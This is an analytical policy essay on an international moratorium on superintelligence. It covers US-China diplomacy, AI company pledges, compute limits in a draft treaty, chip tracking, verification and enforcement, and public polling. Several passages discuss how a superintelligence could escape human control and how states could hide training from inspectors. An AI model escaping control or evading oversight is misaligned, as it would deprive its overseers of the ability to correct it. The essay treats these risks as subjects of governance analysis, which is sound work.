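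China's policy on open models is another difficulty. At the Security Council its ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source AI and warned against forming cliques and making others take sides. Open models let poorer countries use AI without depending on an American company. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A moratorium could allow open models well short of superintelligence, but China would have to accept a limit on their capabilities.

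At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi did agree to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs", and a channel for reporting accidents wouldn't prevent them. It would still be useful, because if an AI agent from one country broke into a power grid in the other, the two governments could quickly find out whether it was an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later, though they had been negotiating about tests for years.

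### What the companies have offered

Hunt cites Demis Hassabis's remark at Davos as evidence that even the people racing to build superintelligence would like to stop. An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," he replied. He added that a halt by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed to at least minimum standards, and that international cooperation was difficult at the moment.

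Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question with extremely strict conditions. No company can know that all its rivals everywhere have stopped. Google DeepMind could keep racing without contradicting him as long as one other laboratory in any country did the same.

Hassabis said that he would want to pause if he were certain that everyone else would. In the first version of the game, a player in that position should race, so his answer implies that he thinks winning alone is worth less than stopping together. If the other leading developers agree with him, they need a way to trust each other more than they need to be persuaded.

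Several of them seemed to agree in September. On the 12th Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis all said they supported a coordinated slowdown by the industry, and more than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favour (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, 2026). The executives were asking for less than Hassabis's hypothetical pause, because a slowdown would let development continue and the industry could coordinate it before every country had joined.

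*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies called the warnings overblown or self-serving. The warnings could be self-serving, since rules that slow everyone down can protect the companies already in front. But that is a poor reason for a government to do nothing, because it can write different rules from the ones it suspects the companies want. The companies also need the government's help because rivals that agree among themselves to hold back a product may break American competition law.

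On 23 September Amodei and Altman took their appeal to the UN Security Council. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Their requests fell short of a ban, and governments could grant all of them without stopping the race to superintelligence. Amodei wanted governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them.

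Both men also promised to slow down by themselves if necessary. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," Altman told the Council, and he denied that OpenAI was locked in a race that prevented it from doing so again. These promises are hard to reconcile with Hunt's picture of companies that cannot stop, and with the companies' own behaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the short time since they called for a slower pace. They had not strictly broken their word, because releasing a finished model is not the same as training a more capable one, but customers and rivals would have noticed no slowdown.

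### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic went further in November by delaying the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. The company disclosed the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it.

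He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair for Anthropic, because if it is three months ahead of a competitor, it has risked about half of its lead.

The world gains much less time from the delay. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. That is about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The main reason is that Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments, so the model they start training in January may well be better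 than the one they would have started in November. The forecasting model involves a lot of guesswork, but even if its estimate were five times too low, the delay would gain the world only about two weeks.

Amodei's essay also proposes a rule that would do more. A company with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. This is meant to stop each generation of AI from immediately speeding up the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version by itself. Lifland's figures allow a comparison:

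| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3½–5 months |

The waiting period works better than the delayed training run because it applies to every new generation of models and to the research itself. It is also easier to describe in a law than superintelligence. But it delays progress by only months, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes international coordination is probably necessary.

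Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. His plan includes coordination with China, but as a supplement to American rules.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is the best available answer to the objection that nobody can risk pausing first. A leader can pause for a while without getting the 0 in the table, because it can start again before its rival overtakes it. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, though, the talks would have to move far faster than they did for any treaty Hunt cites, except perhaps in the final months of negotiating the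 1980s missile treaty.

### What Britain can offer

Britain's influence over the United States and China depends on what they need from it. Its best asset is AISI. The American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Governments that want to know what a model can do have few other places to ask. AISI also coordinates an international network of public AI testing bodies, which began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Those bodies could agree on common tests without waiting for a treaty. However, China is not a member, and the network has no power over companies.

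Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which makes Britain one of the few countries besides the United States and China with a frontier AI laboratory. British inspectors could test their methods there, much as Britain once held practice inspections at its own chemical plants. These trials could help show that inspection is practical, but British threats against the company would carry little weight because Google could move the work abroad.

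Britain has so little of the world's computing power that switching off every AI chip in the country would barely slow the race to superintelligence. A government-commissioned review in 2023 put Britain's share of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers at 1.3 per cent. That figure is old and leaves out many private data centres, but Britain is widely thought to be well behind the leaders.

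Its diplomatic record is mixed too. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign. The government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Hunt could defend the refusal as a demand for something tougher, but many of the countries that signed saw Britain siding with Washington, and Britain will be asking some of them for support in 2027.

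Some campaigners think that countries of Britain's size could do more than host meetings. In 2025, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and three co-authors proposed that middle powers ban superintelligence among themselves, monitor one another, and restrict trade in the relevant technology with countries that stay out. As the group grew, the restrictions would hurt countries outside it more, until even the superpowers found it better to join. In the game, this penalty reduces the 4 to a 2.

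The idea is somewhat plausible because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through several middle powers. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. South Korea makes much of the memory those chips need, and Japan makes many of the chemicals. If these countries acted together, they could slow the American companies as well as the Chinese ones. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and South Korea and Japan rely on American troops for their defence. Washington could retaliate with far more harm than Britain could compensate them for. Britain controls no comparable part of the supply chain, so it would be asking others to bear most of the burden.

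Canada would be a natural first partner. Geoffrey Hinton lives in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, the country has its own AI safety institute, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, called for solidarity among middle powers in his speech at Davos in January. But his call was about middle powers in general, and a trade dispute with the United States over superintelligence would go much further. The campaign group PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023 and wants a global halt to training the most powerful models, has organised protests in several countries.

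### Where to negotiate

China prefers the UN, where every country has a voice. Britain has a permanent seat on the Security Council and chaired its first meeting on AI in 2023. France convened another in September 2026, where its foreign minister compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. But the United States can veto any binding resolution, and Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme" to control AI. For now, Britain can argue for a moratorium at the UN, but it is a poor place to reach agreement on one.

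The G20 suits Britain better. Both superpowers belong to it, and as chair in 2027 Britain will set the agenda and circulate the first drafts. However, the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and the other members issued a declaration without it. They could do the same with the Manchester Compact, but American companies would then have no obligation to follow it.

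Chatham House argued in February that progress would come from smaller expert and regional meetings, whose results governments could later take to the big summits. It suggested working through scientist-led groups, which can build trust across political divides, and through countries that are good at building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland. Britain is well placed to do this through AISI, which could work with Chinese and American scientists on how to measure loss of control, or on what an inspector would need to see, without first asking either government to promise anything.

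The timetable is the plan's weak point, because Burnham hopes that leaders will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, and some forecasters think superintelligence could arrive before then. If Britain wants even a temporary halt, it cannot wait until that summit to raise the subject. Trump and Xi were both due at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham could ask them there to let their experts start work.

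## Checking that everyone complies

Hunt's article does not explain how anyone would check compliance with a moratorium. In the 29 January debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Tarassenko called a moratorium "unenforceable", and Lord Markham thought superintelligence would be "much easier to hide" than a nuclear weapon. Markham worried that nobody would notice a violation, while Tarassenko's term also covers violations that people notice but cannot stop.

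The most detailed reply comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty of fifteen articles to show what the prohibition in the Superintelligence Statement could look like in practice. They published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and later revised it. They believe the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not exist.

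### The draft agreement

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that ability. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the treaty's measurable limits is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to check the limits.

The main limits apply to the number of operations used in training:

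- **Above 10²⁴ operations**, nobody may train a model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, a developer must report the run in advance, get approval, use only methods from an approved list and accept monitoring.
- **Below 10²²**, there are no restrictions on the size of the run.
- **Further training of models that already exist** may use at most 10²³ operations.

These limits are strict. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is ten times the 10²⁴ limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using the models they already had, but no company could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need, and they wanted a margin for error.

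The rest of the system tracks the chips. Governments would have to register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to draw up the register and would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would need approval and would have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

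Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, though small clusters might have to move into shared buildings. Inspectors would have continuous access to these sites, with cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gave the same results. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

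The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites outside this system. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

### Why chips are the usual point of control

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the high-speed memory, and production depends on ASML's chip-printing machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, and could halt production if tracking failed.

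China is developing its own supply chain, so its government would have to open those factories too. Another complication is that TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. The draft suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

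Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the power lines to such a site are visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s.

A smaller cluster is harder to see, but it also takes longer to break the limit:

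*seconds needed = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used)*

For 1,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 per cent of capacity, the calculation is:

*10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days*

With 100 chips it takes about 290 days. Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50 per cent use and faster, less precise arithmetic. They base their schedule for finding clusters on those times.

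| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ at 40% use | Time on Scher and colleagues' assumptions | When inspectors should be watching it | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 | Sometimes |
| 100 | 290 days | 117 days | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 | No |

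Inspectors should find clusters of most sizes shortly before they could finish a forbidden training run. The largest sites could finish one within hours, so governments would have to know where those sites were before the treaty took effect, and intelligence agencies probably already know.

The last row shows an inconsistency in the draft. Governments have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips, but the schedule allows two years to find the smallest ones. Many governments would therefore break the treaty unintentionally in its first months, which would make it harder to spot those hiding something.

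Passing 10²⁴ operations would be a breach, but it would not produce a superintelligence by any method known today. A run a thousand times larger would take 100,000 chips about 290 days, and Markham is wrong to think that a rogue state or terrorist group could easily hide a project of that size. His objection is much stronger if superintelligence needs far less computing power.

### How the limits lose their grip

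**Better algorithms** are the most serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, work that takes 100 chips 290 days now would take them 96 days next year, 32 days the year after, and 11 days the year after that. Single discoveries can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself.

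The treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately, subject to approval within 30 days. But if the limits kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong even if it were possible, so their draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Officials would allow some of this research under supervision and prohibit the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Medical tools and other specialised applications would remain legal.

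The London laboratory whose model does its own AI research would have to stop under these rules, however few chips it used, but someone would first have to find out what it was doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace and research needs relatively few chips. It suggests secure channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and financial intelligence about hiring and chip rentals.

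Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They find this somewhat reassuring because governments could keep in touch with many of these people. It is less reassuring now than in 2025, because AI agents increasingly do work that used to require people. Interviews and whistleblowers can only expose a project that people know about, and a secret laboratory in 2027 might need far fewer employees than one in 2025, leaving fewer people who might report it.

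**Chips already sold** are hard to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. A chip's owner may also be known without its location. Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of all the chips to particular sites, though it was looking only for large sites.

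If a government secretly gathered 1 per cent of those 4.5 million chips, its 45,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 15 hours at the speed assumed above. Governments could do better than Epoch AI, which relied on public sources, because they can demand sales records and send in the police. But there is also a black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

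Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus mainly on monitoring known chips and less on finding hidden ones. Yet finding hidden chips is the task that becomes impossible first as violations require less computing. If governments tracked all new chips reliably, they would have to search for old ones only once, when the agreement began. That is a good reason to start tracking chips before anyone has agreed on a treaty.

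**Training can be spread across several sites.** Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together do a large training run, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. Limiting how fast data can travel between groups of chips is one promising precaution. Training needs far more of this traffic than running a finished model does, so people could still use existing AI. However, this works only at sites inspectors know about.

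Anyone can build on a **downloadable model** instead of training one from scratch. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models. The draft sets a lower limit on further training to stop people from improving published models much, but 100 chips would reach that limit in 29 days.

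A related difficulty has grown since Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. They concentrated on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence just by running. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. A data centre that trained nothing could now be doing forbidden research by running an existing model. Inspectors would have to look at what the models were working on, which is much harder and more intrusive than counting operations. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and gave it as a reason not to wait.

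### What inspectors could use now

The methods of checking compliance that are ready to use mostly rely on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that would be largely independent. Three of them use whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies, and governments could start on these with little preparation. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. A determined state could probably get round all three of these until engineers have done a good deal more work. The weakness of the methods based on people is that they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

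Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 technical methods and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records are usable today. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to deceive it. Reliable meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035, which may well be too late.

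A test that is 95 per cent accurate can still be a poor basis for an accusation. If investigators apply it to 1,000 sites, one of which is hiding a forbidden project, it will probably flag that site, but it will also flag about 50 innocent ones. If all of them were in one country, inspecting them would use up two and a half years of the draft's challenge inspections. Investigators would therefore need to combine several kinds of evidence before asking to inspect a site.

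A moratorium would not have to wait for better technology, though, because physical access can often replace it, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras straight away. If states did not trust the monitoring, they could let each other see all the work on their chips or, as a last resort, unplug the chips and let inspectors confirm it, as *The Closing Window* (2026) describes. Inspectors can easily check that a chip is unplugged without learning any secrets, but companies would lose their income from existing AI and their customers would lose the service.

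This answers Tarassenko fairly well for known chips. Governments can verify that these chips are not training anything forbidden if they are willing to give up either some secrecy or some business. Better technology would reduce how much they have to give up.

Inspections could seriously compromise secrecy, because inspectors might see customers' data and military plans as well as companies' methods. Baker and colleagues suggest checking sensitive work inside small computing centres that both sides have secured, so that neither side can take the data away. Nobody has yet built the whole system. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and they would limit it to projects using thousands of chips. The draft's 16-chip threshold is far lower, so it would catch more violations but would also bring many universities and small companies under international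 supervision.

Scher and colleagues try to reassure governments by replacing some physical inspection of sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, with automated checks. Governments would probably insist on something like this. But a state that wanted to build superintelligence in secret would likely do it at such a site, and the automated checks, unlike physical inspection, are not ready.

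Ansari thinks the equipment for checking a treaty must reveal tampering but need not be tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras in this way. A broken seal does not prove that a country is making a bomb, but the country has to explain it. Britain could help develop such equipment.

### Where Markham's nuclear comparison holds

Markham's comparison is weakest at the start of the supply chain. Uranium is found in many countries, and North Korea could mine its own. It could not make advanced AI chips such as the H100, because their production depends on a handful of companies.

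The comparison with nuclear weapons supports Markham once the chips have left the factory. Only whoever holds a bomb's worth of uranium can use it, whereas anyone can quickly copy a finished model and send it abroad. Inspectors can detect the radiation from nuclear material, but a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one being used to answer customers' questions. The computing that AI needs has also been falling by roughly two-thirds a year, while physicists have found no way to cut the uranium needed for a bomb by even a third a year.

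North Korea is a better example of failed enforcement than of successful hiding. Inspectors suspected in the early 1990s that it had not declared all its plutonium, more than a decade before its first nuclear test. Other governments knew a great deal about the programme and tried negotiations and sanctions, but they were unwilling to risk a war. A moratorium on superintelligence could fail in the same way even if inspectors detected every violation.

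### Who judges a breach

Under the draft, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If its explanation is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to an Executive Council, which can order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it could act.

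This arrangement would work reasonably well against a smaller country that the United States and China both wanted to stop, but not against either of them, because each could block a finding that it had broken the treaty and even a challenge inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each government's intelligence agencies to watch the other country, with access to everything the treaty's inspectors learn.

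Hunt wants Britain to lead the moratorium, but the most detailed plan for one gives Britain no seat on the council that would run it, though the council could invite others to join. Britain might still supply inspectors or help settle technical disputes, and it could be useful for a country other than the two main suspects to do this work.

Sanctions are the obvious response to a breach, and the draft recommends trying trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans before anything more drastic. Refusing to sell chips to countries outside the agreement could work while so few companies make them. It would work much less well against the United States, where Nvidia is based, or against China if it can supply itself. Other countries also trade so much with both that serious sanctions would hurt their own economies too. Sanctions usually take years to work, while a forbidden training run might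 take weeks.

If sanctions failed, or there was no time for them, the draft would allow a member to sabotage an AI project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The member would not need permission first, but it would need "credible evidence" and would have to act proportionately, publish its reasons and stop once the threat had gone. The council would review the attack afterwards, but America or China could veto any condemnation.

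Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They argue that states would act this way in any case, and that clear rules would deter cheating and restrain abuse. But the UN Charter recognises the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but it is hard to believe that China would keep that promise if American missiles hit a data centre near Shanghai, or that the United States would if the roles were reversed. Countries outside the agreement would not have made that promise. A war between nuclear powers could kill hundreds of millions of people, and a government that ordered a strike would risk such a war to prevent a disaster whose probability nobody can measure.

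Mistakes are a further danger. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because their intelligence agencies wrongly believed it had weapons of mass destruction. Robin Butler, who signed the September letter to Burnham, led the official British review of that intelligence. Evidence about a secret AI project would often be weaker, since analysts might have to infer the project's existence from electricity use and the movements of a few researchers. Force can also make checking harder. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but inspectors lost track of much of Iran's uranium afterwards.

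Kill switches would be less violent. Markham wanted heavy investment in research into whether developers could build them into AI systems, and said that if it worked, Britain should offer the method to the world. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. This would make a threat to stop a violator much more believable, but it would also let a hostile government, or a hacker who stole the codes, shut down the other side's computers without a violation. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action, which is safer but brings back the veto.

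Between the United States and China, the most credible penalty is simply that the other side starts building again. The earlier game shows how good the inspections would have to be for that threat to work. In the version that favours racing, a state gets 3 if both pause, 4 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Let *q* be the chance that its rival discovers a secret project early enough to catch up:

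*cheating pays 4(1 − q) + 1q = 4 − 3q*

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is worse whenever *q* is above one third. Inspectors would not have to catch every violation. But if a government believed that racing alone was worth 10, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 78 per cent. Early discovery matters most, because if a country learned of its rival's superintelligence only after it was finished, restarting its own programme would not help.

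## Deciding when the moratorium should end

If the inspections worked, a moratorium could last for decades, so its members would want to know before joining how it could end. Hunt does not explain this in his article. The Superintelligence Statement, his starting point, sets two conditions for resuming work: scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. It includes no test for either.

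Supporters describe the first condition in different ways. The Statement requires a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". Lord Browne, who signed it, wrote for RUSI that scientists must agree that it *can* be developed safely. Lord Clement-Jones wanted agreement on *how* it can be done, as Parallel Parliament records. A convincing theory might be enough to show that superintelligence can be safe, but to say that it *will* be, scientists would also have to predict that every developer will use the safe method, including careless or rushed ones.

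Yoshua Bengio goes further in Hardin's press release, saying scientists must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when somebody misuses them. It is hard to see how a superintelligence could meet that standard, because anything that knew enough biology to cure most diseases would also know how to cause them.

### Testing for a scientific consensus

The simplest test is a survey. Governments could end the moratorium once, say, 90 per cent of AI researchers agreed that developers could control a superintelligence. But only about 15 per cent of the researchers asked replied to the large survey of 2023, and at that response rate, 90 per cent of replies would be 13.5 per cent of everyone asked. The share who saw a serious risk also varied by 13 points depending on the wording, so whoever wrote the question might decide the result. A researcher who sees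 a 5 per cent chance of disaster might still answer "safe" unless the question states how much risk is acceptable.

An international panel could weigh the evidence and explain its reasoning. The International AI Safety Report already has a panel of government nominees, and Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in January that Britain had helped shape a new scientific panel on AI at the UN. But governments choose the members, so if the panel had to be unanimous, one government could prolong the moratorium forever by appointing somebody who would never agree to end it. Governments might also insist on approving the text line by line, as they do with the summaries of UN climate reports.

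The third option is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Britain has required one for every offshore oil and gas installation since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. The operator makes the argument, and work cannot go ahead until the regulator accepts it.

If the London laboratory wrote a safety case for its model, it could argue that the model is unable to escape human control, that it is able to but would not try, or that other safeguards would stop it if it did. Developers of today's models can rely heavily on the first argument, because testers can check what a model fails to do. That argument would not work for a superintelligence, which would be better than people at nearly everything. The case would have to rest on evidence about the system's motives and the safeguards around it, and AISI's directors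 found that evidence lacking in November.

| Test | Who could keep the halt in place | Who could end it too early |
|---|---|---|
| Survey with a 90% threshold | Just over a tenth of those who reply | Companies that employ many of the researchers, or whoever words the question |
| Unanimous international panel | Any government with a nominee | Governments that agree to appoint compliant members |
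| Safety case | The regulator, or a minister who gives it too few staff | A lenient regulator, perhaps under pressure from its own government |

A safety case is the best of these because outsiders can challenge each step of a written argument. But one regulator's acceptance is not a broad consensus, and if one were enough, companies would take their projects to the most lenient country. An agreement could require the company to publish the case, a panel of outside scientists to review it, and regulators in several countries, including the United States and China, to accept it. Each regulator could veto a restart, which would make a mistaken restart unlikely but would also delay a justified one.

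### Baroness Harding's commission

None of these tests settles how much risk is acceptable. Scientists might all agree that the chance of losing control was 1 per cent and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because that is a moral question.

Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer and former telecoms executive, told the Lords on 26 January that she worried AISI was trying to work out what superintelligence "does, rather than what it should do". She asked for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, modelled on Mary Warnock's committee on embryology. Baroness Lloyd replied that AISI studied the science and implications of AI, worked with other research institutes on what it would mean for society and the economy, and published its findings. She said this approach "is bearing great fruit", according to Westminster Brief. She did not say whether the government would consider a commission.

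Lord Tarassenko backed Harding three days later. He suggested that the Alan Turing Institute could run the commission and that it should consult a range of experts, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, whom he had named in his speech. These four disagree enough to make consulting them worthwhile, but Amodei and Hassabis run companies that a moratorium would stop, so they should give evidence and leave the conclusions to others. Lloyd answered the debate without mentioning the idea.

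Tarassenko offered the commission as an alternative to a moratorium, but it would also work well during one. It could propose a maximum acceptable risk and a test of public consent before anyone had a finished system to sell. It would have to work quickly. Warnock's committee took two years to report, and at that speed a commission appointed in January 2027 would finish in 2029.

### What the polls show about public buy-in

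The most relevant British poll is one YouGov carried out for the campaign group ControlAI. Perrigo (2025) reported it for TIME in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, and ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives further figures. The pollster Public First asked about superintelligence in 2024, in research also published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation (2024).

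In the United States, the Future of Life Institute released its own poll with the Statement. Two other polls come from organisations that do not campaign on AI. One is Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran the other, which *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes.

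| Who ran the poll | When, and who answered | Question, as published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | 16–17 January 2025, 2,344 UK adults online | "halting the quick development of superintelligence" | 73% in favour |
| YouGov for ControlAI | The same people | Outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Public First | 2024, UK adults | Whether "trying to create a superintelligence is a good idea" | 21% said it was |
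| Future of Life Institute | Released October 2025, US adults | No superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64% agreed |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, US adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| AP and NORC | Published 8 October 2026, US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

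Wording makes a large difference even within one poll. Sixty per cent of ControlAI's respondents supported outlawing smarter-than-human AI, but support was 13 points higher for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence. Someone who only wants companies to slow down can support the second proposal, so the 60 per cent figure is the better guide to support for a ban. That is still a clear majority, but ControlAI chose the questions and calls the results a "public mandate" for policies it already wanted.

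The American figures of 63 and 64 per cent are similar but measure different things. The Future of Life Institute asked about a prohibition, while Pew and the AP asked only about speed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) comes closer to testing the difference. Most Americans in that poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. The same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that would stop much of that development. The results probably differ because people who want some action will back a bill when a pollster describes one, but choose something milder when the pollster offers it. The CBS question was also about AI in general, which is much more than Hunt wants to halt.

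In the British research from 2024, a ban on new AI research was the only policy tested that more people called a bad idea than a good one, although only 21 per cent liked the idea of trying to create a superintelligence. The opposition to a research ban is a problem for the headline of Hunt's article, which refers to a moratorium on superintelligence *research*, but not for the text, which refers to a moratorium on development. Forty per cent had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence, and opinions about something so unfamiliar can change quickly.

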